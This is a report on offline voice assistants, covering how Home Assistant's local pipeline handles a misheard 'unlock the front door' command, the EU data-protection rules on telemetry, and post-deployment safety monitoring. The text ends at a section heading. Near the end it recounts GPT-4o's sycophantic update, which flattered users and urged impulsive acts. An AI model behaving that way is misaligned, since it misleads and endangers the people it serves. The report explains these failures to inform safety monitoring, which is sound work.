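# Offline voice assistants: data protection by design and the loss of developer telemetry for safety monitoring

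## How an offline voice assistant works and what its developer can see

A voice assistant is software that people operate by speaking to it. It may run on a phone, television, car or smart speaker, and people use it to switch on lights, set timers or ask about the weather. The best-known assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, send a recording of each request to the company's servers, where larger computers work out what the person wants. An offline voice assistant recognises the speech, interprets it and responds on hardware in the user's possession, without sending the request to a server.

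The main attraction of an offline voice assistant is privacy. A voice can reveal age, accent, education, health and emotional state as well as words, according to *On the Record* (2020), a white paper from CNIL, the French data protection authority. If the speech never leaves the home, the developer (whoever makes and supplies the assistant) cannot listen to it or leak it. This fits well with data protection by design, the EU legal duty to build privacy into the handling of personal data from the start.

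But developers of cloud assistants learn about faults and misuse from those same recordings and from logs, which are time-ordered records of what a system did. Data that a product sends to its developer about its operation is called telemetry. An offline assistant sends little or no telemetry, so a fault can persist in many homes without the developer knowing.

### One command, from the microphone to the lock

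Home Assistant is open-source software that controls lights, heating, locks and other equipment from a small computer in the home. Its voice assistant, Assist, can run entirely on that computer. Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines*, a page for programmers, describes the work in four stages: wake-word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. Suppose somebody on the way to bed says "Okay Nabu, lock the front door" to make sure the door is locked, and it already is.

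"Okay Nabu" is the wake word. The microphone is on before anyone says it, but according to CNIL, an assistant on standby needs to buffer only a few seconds of sound. A small model keeps estimating the probability that the latest sound contains the wake word, and the assistant starts when the estimate passes a cutoff. According to *Micro Wake Word*, ESPHome's manual for a detector that runs on cheap microphone units, a higher cutoff gives fewer false activations, in which the assistant starts although nobody addressed it, but also makes the detector miss more real calls. When an Echo speaker detects its wake word, Amazon's servers check the same audio with more computing power and end the stream if they do not find the word too, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. An offline device cannot use this kind of cloud check. The data from this stage are an identifier for the wake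 word and the time of detection.

Next, a recogniser turns the speech into text. Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant* describes two programs for this. Speech-to-Phrase transcribes only a limited set of commands, and takes less than a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer. Whisper, a model from OpenAI, tries to transcribe any speech, but it takes about eight seconds on the same machine and needs something like a small desktop PC to finish in under one. Because Speech-to-Phrase can only output commands on its list, a misheard request may well come out as a different valid command.

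The speech recognizer chooses among candidate transcripts. Amazon (2023), describing Alexa, gives the example of a question about the weather in Menlo Park, where one candidate starts with "what" and another with "watt". In the bedtime example, the recognizer chooses the wrong candidate, "unlock the front door". This stage produces the transcript and the times at which the speech began and ended.

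The assistant then has to interpret the text. *Voice Chapter 11* (Home Assistant, 2025) explains that Assist compares the text with sentence templates such as "turn off lights in the {area}". Since September 2025, Assist has also had a "fuzzy matcher", at first only for English, that handles extra words and unusual phrasing. If the rules find no match, a large language model (LLM) can take over. *How to build a private Alexa alternative with Home Assistant* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends Qwen3 8B, a model of about 5.2 gigabytes that runs on a computer in the home. "It's dark in the kitchen" matches no template, but an LLM can infer that somebody wants the light on. When the rules fail, the assistant usually refuses the request, whereas an LLM can also fail by doing something that nobody asked for. Neither method solves the problem with the door, because "unlock the front door" is a valid command.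 The data at this step are the input text and the assistant's response.

The lock then turns if the assistant has access to it. Users have to "expose" a device to Assist before they can control it by voice, which Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains is meant to stop people from operating locks and garage doors by accident. *Best practices with Assist* adds that Assist has access to nothing until the user grants it. Yet Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, a thread on the project's forum, reports that Assist had access to one of two door locks by default, when he expected it to have access to neither. One forum post does not establish a general defect, but it shows the kind of discrepancy that a developer without telemetry cannot count.

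In the last step, Piper, Home Assistant's speech synthesiser, can read out a confirmation such as "Turned on the lights". Since October 2025, however, Assist has played a short beep instead if the action took place in the same area of the home as the microphone. Home Assistant's reasoning is that the person can see or hear the result anyway, which is true for a lamp but less certain for a door lock. If the speaker and the front door are both in the hall, someone who asks Assist to lock the door hears the same beep whether the door is now locked or unlocked.

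Set-ups with an LLM keep the spoken reply, and they reopen the microphone after the LLM asks a question so that the user can answer. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) presents this as a convenience, but in *My Journey to a reliable and enjoyable locally hosted voice assistant*, a user describes how false activations led to a loop because the LLM ended every response with a question.

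All of these stages can report errors. The pipeline has error codes for a missing speech engine, a wake word that never came and speech that yielded no text, among others. It has no code for a wrong transcript, because the software has nothing to compare the transcript with, so the log of the bedtime command shows no errors. Only the audio would show the mistake, and Assist saves audio only if the user switches on debug recording. The files then stay on the user's machine. Home Assistant's *Assist pipeline* advises users to switch recording off after reproducing a problem, since in some set-ups it saves everything the microphone picks up while Assist waits for the wake word.

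### Three degrees of offline

Some devices never connect to a network. They keep the software installed at the factory, and the developer learns of a fault only if someone reports it.

Others process all speech locally but go online for updates. A fully local Home Assistant set-up usually works this way. The connection could carry telemetry, but updating doesn't require sending any data about the speech. The update server needs a network address to reply to, and often needs a version number.

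A hybrid assistant handles easy requests locally and sends hard ones to a server. Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) describes a setting, "prefer handling commands locally", that tries the built-in rules first and passes on only the requests they cannot match. If the user has chosen a cloud LLM, those requests go to its provider. Home Assistant also sends that provider the conversation history so that people can ask follow-up questions, and the history includes recent commands that the home computer had already handled. A hybrid is therefore not an offline assistant in the sense used here. One microphone unit can still serve both kinds, because Home Assistant lets users assign one wake word to a local pipeline and another to a cloud pipeline.

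People easily confuse hybrid assistants with offline ones, as some did with Amazon's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option. TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* explains that the option only moved speech recognition onto the device. The Echo speaker transcribed the request, sent the text to Amazon's cloud and deleted the audio, so Amazon still received the words of every request. When Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, some of the press nevertheless treated this as the end of local processing on Echo speakers.

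Amazon said it withdrew the option because Alexa's new generative AI features rely on processing in the cloud, and that less than 0.03% of customers used it. That figure is weak evidence about demand for offline assistants. The option was available on only three Echo models, only in the United States and only in English, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, and customers had to find it in the settings.

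### What telemetry can contain

Telemetry ranges from a version number to a full recording. The table orders the main kinds by how much they usually reveal about a household and applies each to the door example.

| Telemetry | Example | What it shows of the misheard command |
|---|---|---|
| Version and crash data | Software version, type of computer, crash report | Nothing, since the software did not crash |
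| Event counters | Number of activations, unlock commands and errors per day | One more unlock command, like any other |
| Confidence scores | The recogniser's probability for the text it chose | Perhaps a low score, if the two candidates were close |
| Transcripts | "Unlock the front door" | A valid command, and a hint if a request to lock the door follows at once |
| Audio | The recording of the request | The mistake itself, to anyone who listens |

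For this fault, the data most useful to the developer are also the most intrusive. This ranking is only rough, because even a seemingly harmless hourly count of commands shows when somebody is at home.

Home Assistant collects the first kind, and only from users who opt in. Home Assistant's *Analytics* lists what a user can share: a unique identifier for the installation, the software version, the country, the names of installed components, and counts of items such as users and automations. Crash reports are a separate option and cover only two system components. The project can therefore learn that a home has Whisper installed, but nothing about commands that Whisper got wrong. Its public dashboard shows 661,006 active installations, and Home Assistant estimates that less than a fourth of its users opt in, so it doesn't have even the version numbers for most homes.

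Nordic Semiconductor's *Model lifecycle and observability* covers the next two kinds. Nordic makes chips for small connected devices and supplies a software library that records on the device how often a model predicted each class (such as a wake word or command) and with what confidence. The device uploads these statistics from time to time, and the developer looks for patterns. A slow drift over months suggests that the model no longer fits the conditions in which people use it. A lasting drop in confidence may come from a failing microphone or a noisy room, and a sudden jump after an update points to a software bug.

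Nordic Semiconductor points out that the method misses errors in the code that acts on the model's prediction, since the statistics look normal even though the product malfunctions. Rare errors are also hard to see because one misheard command barely changes an average.

Amazon has all five kinds. By default, it receives the recording of each request and makes a transcript. If a customer chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat, according to its *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. It may also keep records of the actions Alexa took, even after a customer deletes the recordings and transcripts. Amazon staff or contractors review what the company describes as an extremely small sample of interactions. In Amazon's example, a customer asked for the weather in Austin and Alexa understood Boston. This is the same kind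 of error as "unlock" for "lock", and a reviewer can catch it because the request is still on a server.

### Assembled parts

Even when an assistant is connected to the internet, its data may not reach the right firm. CNIL distinguishes the company that designs an assistant from those that write applications for it, build it into a device or install it on their premises. In a home-made system, the user takes on several of these roles. The assistant that Popular AI describes combines OpenAI's Whisper, Alibaba's Qwen3 LLM, the Ollama program that runs it, and Piper and the home controls from Home Assistant. The speech services are connected through Home Assistant's *Wyoming Protocol*, which lets users swap them for others or run them on different computers.

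In such a system, Whisper is a file on the user's computer. OpenAI isn't notified when Whisper gets a word wrong, because nobody has built a channel for reporting errors to it. Home Assistant has a channel, but it carries no transcripts. Home Assistant could also do little to change Whisper itself, because OpenAI largely controls the model's development, as Home Assistant wrote in 2025.

In commercial products too, the model maker may see less than the device maker. With Nordic's library, the device maker decides which statistics to collect and where the device sends them. A separate model maker sees them only if the device maker passes them on. Phone apps involve another party. Home Assistant says that crash data from its Android app go to Google if the phone's owner allows it, and that the developers see only aggregated reports.

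### An example with 100,000 devices

This report uses a hypothetical case to compare ways of finding a fault. A developer has sold 100,000 offline voice assistants in the EU, one per home. It makes both the device and the software, so it is clear who should receive any data. All the devices run the same software version, process every command locally and download updates, but they send back no data about their use.

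Every household has given the assistant control of its front-door lock, which a voice command alone can open. Some products are stricter. Google Assistant requires a spoken PIN to unlock a door but not to lock it, according to documentation that a user quotes in another forum thread, *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*.

As with the bedtime command, the recogniser turns a harmless request into "unlock the front door", and the assistant carries it out. Every device has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of this fault each month, so it affects ten homes a month on average. A failure in one home does not change the chance of a failure in another.

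Real faults are seldom spread so evenly. A recogniser that handles an accent poorly will fail repeatedly in the same homes, and microphones from a bad batch will fail together. Assuming that faults are independent simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out these clusters. The example also leaves open whether anyone notices a fault. If nobody tries the door before morning, the household may not know about the fault either.

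## What EU data protection law requires before data leave the device

The developer of the 100,000 assistants could look for the ten affected homes by having the devices report back. Two EU laws apply to that plan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The ePrivacy Directive, an older law that each member state has written into national law, protects the user's device and applies even when the information on it identifies nobody.

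### Minimisation and design

Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means that the controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) must build suitable measures into the system to implement this and the GDPR's other principles. The controller must do so when it plans the processing and keep the measures working while the processing runs. How much it has to do depends on the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people.

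Article 25 also requires that, by default, the system process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This applies to the amount of data, how the controller uses them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Optional telemetry must therefore be off until the user turns it on.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, explained Article 25 in its Guidelines 4/2019. A controller should first ask whether it needs personal data at all. If it does, it should ask whether less detailed data, or totals for many people, would be enough. An assistant that sends no recordings does very well by these criteria. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the authorities that agreed on them also investigate complaints and impose fines.

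Yet the same guidelines give controllers a reason to check how their systems perform. The Board wants controllers to reduce false positives and false negatives, including those caused by biased AI, as part of the accuracy principle. As part of fairness, it wants them to check regularly that their algorithms still work as intended. A controller whose recogniser mishears one accent far more often than others would have trouble showing that it complies with Article 25 if it never checks for such errors.

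### Rules for voices

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) apply the GDPR to products such as Alexa. They separate four common purposes: carrying out requests, improving the speech models, recognising who is speaking, and building profiles for personalised content or advertising. The controller needs a legal basis for each purpose and can't assume that data collected for one may be used for another.

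Safety monitoring is not one of the four purposes. The closest is improving the models, since a developer would study the same misheard requests for both, but safety monitoring may need less data. A reliable count of doors the assistant opened by mistake could be enough to justify switching off voice unlocking, while retraining a recogniser takes recordings or at least transcripts.

Any recording of a voice can be personal data, but stricter rules apply once software turns the voice into a template, or voiceprint, to recognise the speaker. The template counts as biometric data under Article 9 GDPR, and the controller will usually need explicit consent. The EDPB recommends that the device create, store and compare these templates locally. This affects safety work because a developer might want to know whether one member of a household suffers most of the errors, and the device can't sort errors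 by speaker without telling the speakers apart.

Consent is more complicated when children use the assistant. If an online service relies on a child's own consent, the child must be at least 16, or as young as 13 where national law allows it, and a parent must consent for younger children. An assistant in a kitchen responds to anyone who speaks, and it can't detect that the speaker is a young child unless it identifies people by their voices, which brings in the stricter rules on biometric data.

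Visitors usually haven't agreed to the processing of their data. The EDPB distinguishes registered users from unregistered users and people who activate the assistant by accident. A controller that discovers the assistant recorded somebody by mistake should check whether it has a legal basis for each use of the recording, and delete the recording if it has none. Developers therefore have the least right to keep the recordings that would best explain false activations. A device can count suspected false activations without keeping the audio, but developers can't tell from the count what caused them.

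### Whether minimisation forbids telemetry

Article 5's minimisation principle limits data to what a purpose requires, and the controller may choose any legitimate purpose. The principle therefore does not forbid telemetry, even for a product that works without it. Finding out whether an assistant unlocks front doors by mistake is plainly a legitimate purpose. If the developer cannot do that without some data from people's homes, minimisation does not forbid collecting them.

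Under EU data protection law, the developer cannot justify collecting a daily count of unlock commands to find mishearings, however harmless the count looks, because it is useless for that purpose. Audio would serve the purpose, but recording every request in 100,000 homes would mean collecting an enormous amount of it to find about ten errors a month.

The EU Court of Justice treats processing as necessary only if the controller could not reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. For safety monitoring, whether a less intrusive method is as effective depends partly on how common the fault is. Suppose the developer pays 200 households to let it record their requests. If the door fault affects 1 in 10,000 homes each month, this panel would produce about one example every four years, making it a poor substitute for wider collection. If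 a fault affected one home in ten each month, the same panel would produce about 20 examples a month, and the developer would find it hard to explain why it needed data from anyone else.

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Without this rule, a developer could justify almost any collection as safety monitoring, because any recording might contain a fault that nobody has thought of. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote in a 2013 opinion that labels such as "IT-security purposes" are usually too vague without more detail, and the same would be true of "AI safety". "Measuring how often the assistant unlocks a door when nobody asked it to" is specific enough for an authority to check what each field in a report contributes to that purpose.

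Data minimisation restricts exploratory safety monitoring much more than it restricts the measurement of known hazards. A developer can state a precise purpose for collecting data about a hazard it already knows about, but not about a fault it has not yet imagined. Engineers often find such faults by searching logs that they kept for no particular purpose.

### A developer who receives nothing

All these duties fall on a controller, and it is doubtful whether a developer who receives no data is one. Article 25 of the GDPR does not mention manufacturers. Under Recital 78, producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design products, but a recital only explains the aims of a law and creates no duty of its own.

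In Guidelines 4/2019, the EDPB describes producers as enablers. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers, such as hotels or care homes, to use systems with data protection built in, which gives producers a reason to supply them. A family that buys an assistant for its own kitchen doesn't give the manufacturer this reason, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities and the family therefore has no Article 25 duty.

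The household exemption has limits. In 2014, the Court of Justice held that it did not cover a Czech homeowner's security camera that also filmed the street. An assistant that hears only the people in a living room is closer to purely household activity, even when some of them are guests. A landlord who installs one in a tenant's flat, or an employer who puts one in a meeting room, cannot rely on the exemption. A household's exemption does not extend to companies either. Under recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors (firms that handle data on a controller's behalf) that provide the means for household processing. The developer is therefore covered only if it is a controller or a processor.

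An organisation can be a controller of personal data without having access to them. Case C-25/17, decided in July 2018, concerned Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who went from door to door and took notes on the people they met, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community argued that it was not a controller of these notes. The Court held that it could be a controller jointly with its members, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching for which they took the notes. The community did not need to have access to the notes or to have given written instructions about them.

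A later ruling suggests that this does not make a controller of every company that designs a product to process personal data. In 2024 the Court held that IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, could be a joint controller of records about internet users' consent choices. The association had written the rules under which its members created the records, and again it did not matter whether the association had direct access to them. But the Court considered whether the association had exerted influence for its own purposes, and refused to extend its responsibility automatically to everything that other companies did with the data afterwards.

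The developer of the hypothetical assistant strongly influences the means of processing, because it chose the recogniser and decided what the device stores. But the purpose is to carry out the household's requests, and the developer gains nothing from individual requests after selling the device. On these facts, it is probably not a controller of the speech inside the home, although the Court has not decided such a case.

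A small design change could alter that. If the developer makes each device keep 90 days of transcripts for its technicians to study when the device comes in for repair, the data stay in the home but are kept for the developer's purposes and for a period it chose. Under both rulings, the developer could well be a controller from the moment the device writes the first transcript. Article 25 would then apply to the local logs even before anyone at the company had read them.

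Updates can also bring the developer under the GDPR, because the update server receives the device's network address, which can be personal data. The developer is the controller for those addresses because it decides why and how its server handles them, and it must keep them no longer than it needs them. This doesn't make it the controller for what people say to the assistant.

The Digital Omnibus, the pending reform of the GDPR, could change who has to comply with Article 25. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, would have extended the article to processors but not to manufacturers.

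### One upload, step by step

Suppose the developer now issues an update that makes every device send a report each night. The report contains the software version, the number of lock and unlock commands, and the number of times somebody reversed one of these commands within ten seconds. Quick reversals are a rough sign of mishearing, so this report is more useful than a count of commands alone.

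The device has to store the counts before it sends the first report. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent for storing information, or accessing information already stored, in a user's terminal equipment, the directive's term for a connected device. This includes a speaker that reaches the internet through a home router, but the rule does not apply to one that never connects to a public network.

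Under the EDPB's Guidelines 2/2023, an application may use information on the device without triggering Article 5(3) as long as the information stays there. The article can apply once someone obtains that information, or something derived from it, over the network, even if the device computed the result locally. A company "gains access" if its software tells the device to send the result back.

An offline assistant that interprets speech and then deletes it therefore raises little legal difficulty. A log kept only for later upload is harder to classify, because the guidelines also treat a company as storing information when it instructs software on the device to generate that information. A developer can avoid this problem by making the log useful to the household and letting people read and delete it.

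The nightly report needs consent unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers access for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication, so it doesn't apply to a safety report. The second covers what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user explicitly requested. According to the EDPB, a voice assistant can rely on this exception to carry out the user's request, but needs consent to store or access information for any other purpose.

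When a voice-controlled lock has already worked for months without sending anything, it is harder for the developer to argue that nobody wants the lock without safety monitoring and that the monitoring is therefore part of the service. A version number that the device sends when it checks for an update the user wants can reasonably count as part of that service. If the developer later uses those version numbers to study failures, that is another purpose.

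In practice, then, the developer has to ask for consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. Refusals reduce what the developer can learn. If a quarter of the 100,000 households agreed, a higher share than Home Assistant estimates for its own analytics, the nightly report would cover 2.5 of the ten affected homes in an average month, and in about one month in twelve it would cover none of them.

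In addition to meeting the rules on device access, the developer needs a legal basis under the GDPR for handling any personal data in the report. The contract of sale is a weak basis because the EDPB does not generally accept that improving a service is necessary to perform a contract. A legal obligation would be a valid basis if a law such as the AI Act required this particular monitoring. Legitimate interest is more promising, but the developer would have to name a real interest, show that it needs the data and weigh that interest against those of the people concerned. A few counts about a hazardous lock might pass that test, but continuous audio from bedrooms almost certainly would not.

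However, legitimate interest cannot replace the consent that Article 5(3) requires. Because the developer must already ask for consent to the upload and explain its purpose, the EDPB considers consent generally the most suitable basis for the later processing too. But the household member who taps "agree" cannot easily consent for a guest. This is a minor problem for a nightly count and a serious one for transcripts and recordings.

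The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the final step is to check whether the data are anonymous. Data are anonymous if no one could identify a person from them by means reasonably likely to be used, including singling one person out from a group. A report with a device number is not anonymous, because the developer can link reports from the same home over time and perhaps match the number to a sales record. A total for all participating devices would normally be anonymous, but if the developer breaks it down by country, version and date, a cell in the table may cover a single home. Recordings are especially hard to make anonymous because both the voice and the words can identify the speaker.

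Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive protects information on the device whether or not it is personal. Even a report that could never identify anybody therefore needs consent unless an exception applies, although engineers often assume that anonymous data need no permission. Mathematical methods such as differential privacy can make published totals much safer, but they do not remove the consent requirement.

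### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The device-access rule is under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but the data protection part is still pending.

The Commission wanted to move most device access into the GDPR. Under its proposal, Article 5(3) would no longer apply if the user was a natural person and the information "constitutes or leads to" the processing of personal data. A new Article 88a GDPR would govern those cases. It would still generally require consent, but it would add two exceptions to the existing ones, allowing a controller to measure the audience of its own online service and to maintain or restore security without consent.

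The member states' ambassadors agreed a different negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). An earlier compromise had failed to win their approval two weeks before. The new text deletes Article 88a and instead rewrites Article 5(3), with a closed list of six purposes that would need no consent (Rijo, *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, 2026).

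| | Law in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the rule | ePrivacy Directive | GDPR for personal data, ePrivacy Directive for the rest | ePrivacy Directive |
| Access without consent | Transmission; a service the user requested | The same, plus own audience measurement and security | The same four, plus media audience measurement and measurement of contextual advertising |
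| Main test | "Strictly necessary" for a requested service | "Necessary" for a listed purpose | "Solely related to and strictly necessary for" a listed purpose |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | No fixed period | Six months | Four months |

The Council's test is stricter than the Commission's. The word "solely" would be a problem for a developer who collected one set of data for safety, product design and marketing. The text also allows later processing only for the same purpose, so a report that qualified under one exception could not then be used as training data.

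Safety telemetry does not fit the exception for audience measurement well. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the exception's conditions. The results must be anonymous and aggregated, and the provider must produce them itself or through a contractor. It may not share them with third parties, combine them with outside data or use them for anything else. A developer could perhaps accept these conditions, but audience measurement shows how many people use a service, while the developer wants to know how often a door opens by mistake. The Council's May draft also referred to the usage of an "online service", which poorly describes an assistant that works offline.

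The security exception comes closer, but its boundaries are unclear. Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, could not tell from the grammar of the Commission's version whether it protected the security of the terminal equipment or of a service requested by that equipment. They preferred to read it as covering both. The May draft from the Council of the EU named both more clearly and gave cybersecurity, privacy and fraud prevention as examples. Cornelißen describes the October version as covering the "technical security" of the service or the device.

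Three kinds of event could lead an assistant to unlock a front door. An intruder might exploit a software bug to send it a command, someone outside might play a recording of the wake word through an open window, or the assistant might mishear a resident who asked it to lock the door. A security exception would easily cover a report on the first event, and there is a good case that it would cover the second, which also involves an attacker. The third leaves the household with the same unlocked door, but calling a report on it "technical security" stretches the phrase, because nobody attacked anything and the device ran exactly the software its maker intended.

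This boundary works poorly for monitoring because the developer often does not know which kind of event occurred until it has the data. A developer might collect reports of unexpected unlocking as possible attacks and then discover that most were recognition errors. Whether it could then use the reports to correct the recogniser would depend on how broadly regulators and courts interpreted "the same purpose".

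Rijo notes that the Council's list also allows device access that has a basis in EU or national law. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, both contain monitoring duties for some products. A duty that expressly required data from users' devices might provide such a basis. A general duty to monitor a product would be a weaker basis, since a company could monitor it in other ways.

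The Omnibus would also affect processing after the upload. Under the Council's position, companies could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system, and people would keep a right to object. "Operate" could well include safety monitoring. But legitimate interest would provide only the legal basis under the GDPR, and the developer would still need consent or an exception to get the report off the device.

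White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. It would add a separate article on pseudonymised data, which have no direct identifiers but can still be linked to a person by someone with additional information. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a third party that could not identify anyone from them. A device maker could remove the identifiers from its error statistics and give the statistics to a separate model maker, which might have no GDPR duties for them. The device maker would still have GDPR duties, as would a contractor that processed the data on its behalf.

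### Two opposing views, and no position from Parliament

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry trade association, object to the Commission's split between personal and other data. Both point out that it would protect anonymous device data more strictly than personal data, giving companies a reason to keep data identifiable, but they draw opposite conclusions from this.

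DIGITALEUROPE wants to end the separate regime for devices. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) argues that politicians have treated the issue as one of cookie banners, although the rule covers any reading from or writing to a device. DIGITALEUROPE would let companies use every legal basis in the GDPR, including legitimate interest for "security or product safety", service improvement and research. A joint industry statement on the website of BSA, a software trade group, makes a similar demand and asks that security and fraud prevention not depend on consent. Under DIGITALEUROPE's approach, the assistant's developer could send its nightly report without asking for consent, provided that it passed the balancing test and respected objections.

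EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* defends a single rule at the point of access, for personal and other data alike. Its main worry about exceptions is that they depend on the purpose a company states. An authority can observe what a device transmits but not why the company wanted it, and an identifier used for security can later be used for advertising. EDRi would therefore attach technical limits to each exception. Audience data would have to be anonymous and aggregated immediately, without persistent identifiers. Security data could carry only identifiers that change regularly, and the company would have to delete them soon and could not reuse them for analytics or product optimisation.

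EDRi deals better with the problem of purposes that can be stretched, because a limit on identifiers is easier to check than a promise about safety. But its ban on reuse would also stop a developer from correcting a recogniser with reports collected to detect attacks. DIGITALEUROPE is right that consent suits product safety badly. A household that refuses telemetry runs the same risk of an unlocked door as one that agrees, and if many refuse, the fault takes longer to find for everyone. But DIGITALEUROPE's remedy would allow "service improvement" by the same legal route as safety, though it is much less urgent. The Council's list has no narrow exception for serious product hazards, and adding one with EDRi's technical limits would meet much of both complaints.

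The Council's decision to keep device access in the ePrivacy Directive is closer to EDRi's view. A June 2026 letter hosted by Check My Ads (2026) welcomed the same feature of an earlier draft. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, called the first Council compromise a welcome development but still recommended rejecting the whole package. The German, Austrian and Estonian governments voted against the October position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

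Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy organisation noyb counted 248 from the centre-right European People's Party that it considered harmful to privacy. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October.

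Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The Council's text would give member states 24 months after the law enters into force to change their national rules. Even if the two institutions finished by the end of 2027, a developer might have to wait until late 2029 for the new exceptions. Until then, the developer needs each household's consent for the nightly report.

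## What safety monitoring learns from telemetry, and what is lost without it

If some households agree to the nightly report, its value depends on what the developer still needs to find out. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves after release. To monitor a fault such as the unlocked door, the developer has to notice it, estimate how often it happens, reproduce it, work out which events in different homes have the same cause, and confirm that a fix worked.

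| Task | Data it needs | What remains if the devices send nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an unexpected failure | Any sign of trouble from real use, even a vague one | Complaints, and tests by the developer or by outsiders |
| Estimating its rate | A count of failures, and a count of homes or commands to divide it by | A rate in the laboratory, but none for people's homes |
| Reproducing it | The input (usually the audio), the software version and the settings | Everything, once somebody supplies a recording that triggers the fault |
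| Linking events across users | Comparable records from many homes | Whatever users happen to mention |
| Confirming that a fix worked | The same measurement before and after the fix | A laboratory test of the cases already known |

Reproduction suffers least, because one good recording can be enough. Rates and links suffer most, since both need records from many homes.

### Monitoring as practitioners describe it

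Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. They then sorted the attendees' comments and passages from the papers by theme. The document records what practitioners think and does not test any monitoring method.

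It divides monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides a steady service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, and security monitoring covers attacks and misuse. Compliance monitoring checks whether the system follows laws and rules, and the last category covers large-scale impacts on society.

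The door fault is mainly a functionality problem, but it also involves human factors, because a resident who hears the usual beep has no reason to check the lock. Playing a recording of the wake word through a window is a security problem. An offline assistant needs little operational monitoring, since the developer has no speech servers to keep running. The other categories still matter, and the developer has less data for all of them.

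In every category, Rao and colleagues list the risk of infringing security and privacy as a barrier to monitoring. Under that heading they quote an attendee who asked how to monitor a system "in an air-gapped, secure environment", meaning one with no connection to outside networks. They do not answer the question. It is arguably harder to answer for a home than for a government office, where an administrator can read the logs at the machine.

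Attendees also called open-weight models, which anyone can download, "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), a company that hosts a model receives the usage data, but when citizens run the model on their own hardware, the hosts are many and small, and nobody can easily collect data from them at scale. The same difficulty applies to an offline home assistant built on Whisper.

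Developers with plenty of telemetry still often lack a reliable record of what the right output would have been. Attendees called this lack of "ground truth" a barrier to functionality monitoring. It is also why the log of the bedtime command shows no error.

### Noticing a failure nobody expected

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, despite having a great deal of data. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

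According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests on prepared prompts had generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the new version.

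The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Data from real use therefore exposed within days a problem that the earlier tests had missed. But the A/B test was also telemetry, and it was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. User ratings had also contributed to the fault, since OpenAI had added them as a training signal and they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI does not distinguish between what it learned from usage data and what users told it, so the case can't show that telemetry alone would have caught the problem.

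Complaints played a clearer part at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate infrastructure bugs. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic says its own evaluations had not captured the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

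A cloud developer with its own servers and tests still learned about the problem from its users. An offline developer can receive complaints too, but people can only report failures they notice, and a sleeping household may not notice an unlocked door.

### Estimating how common it is

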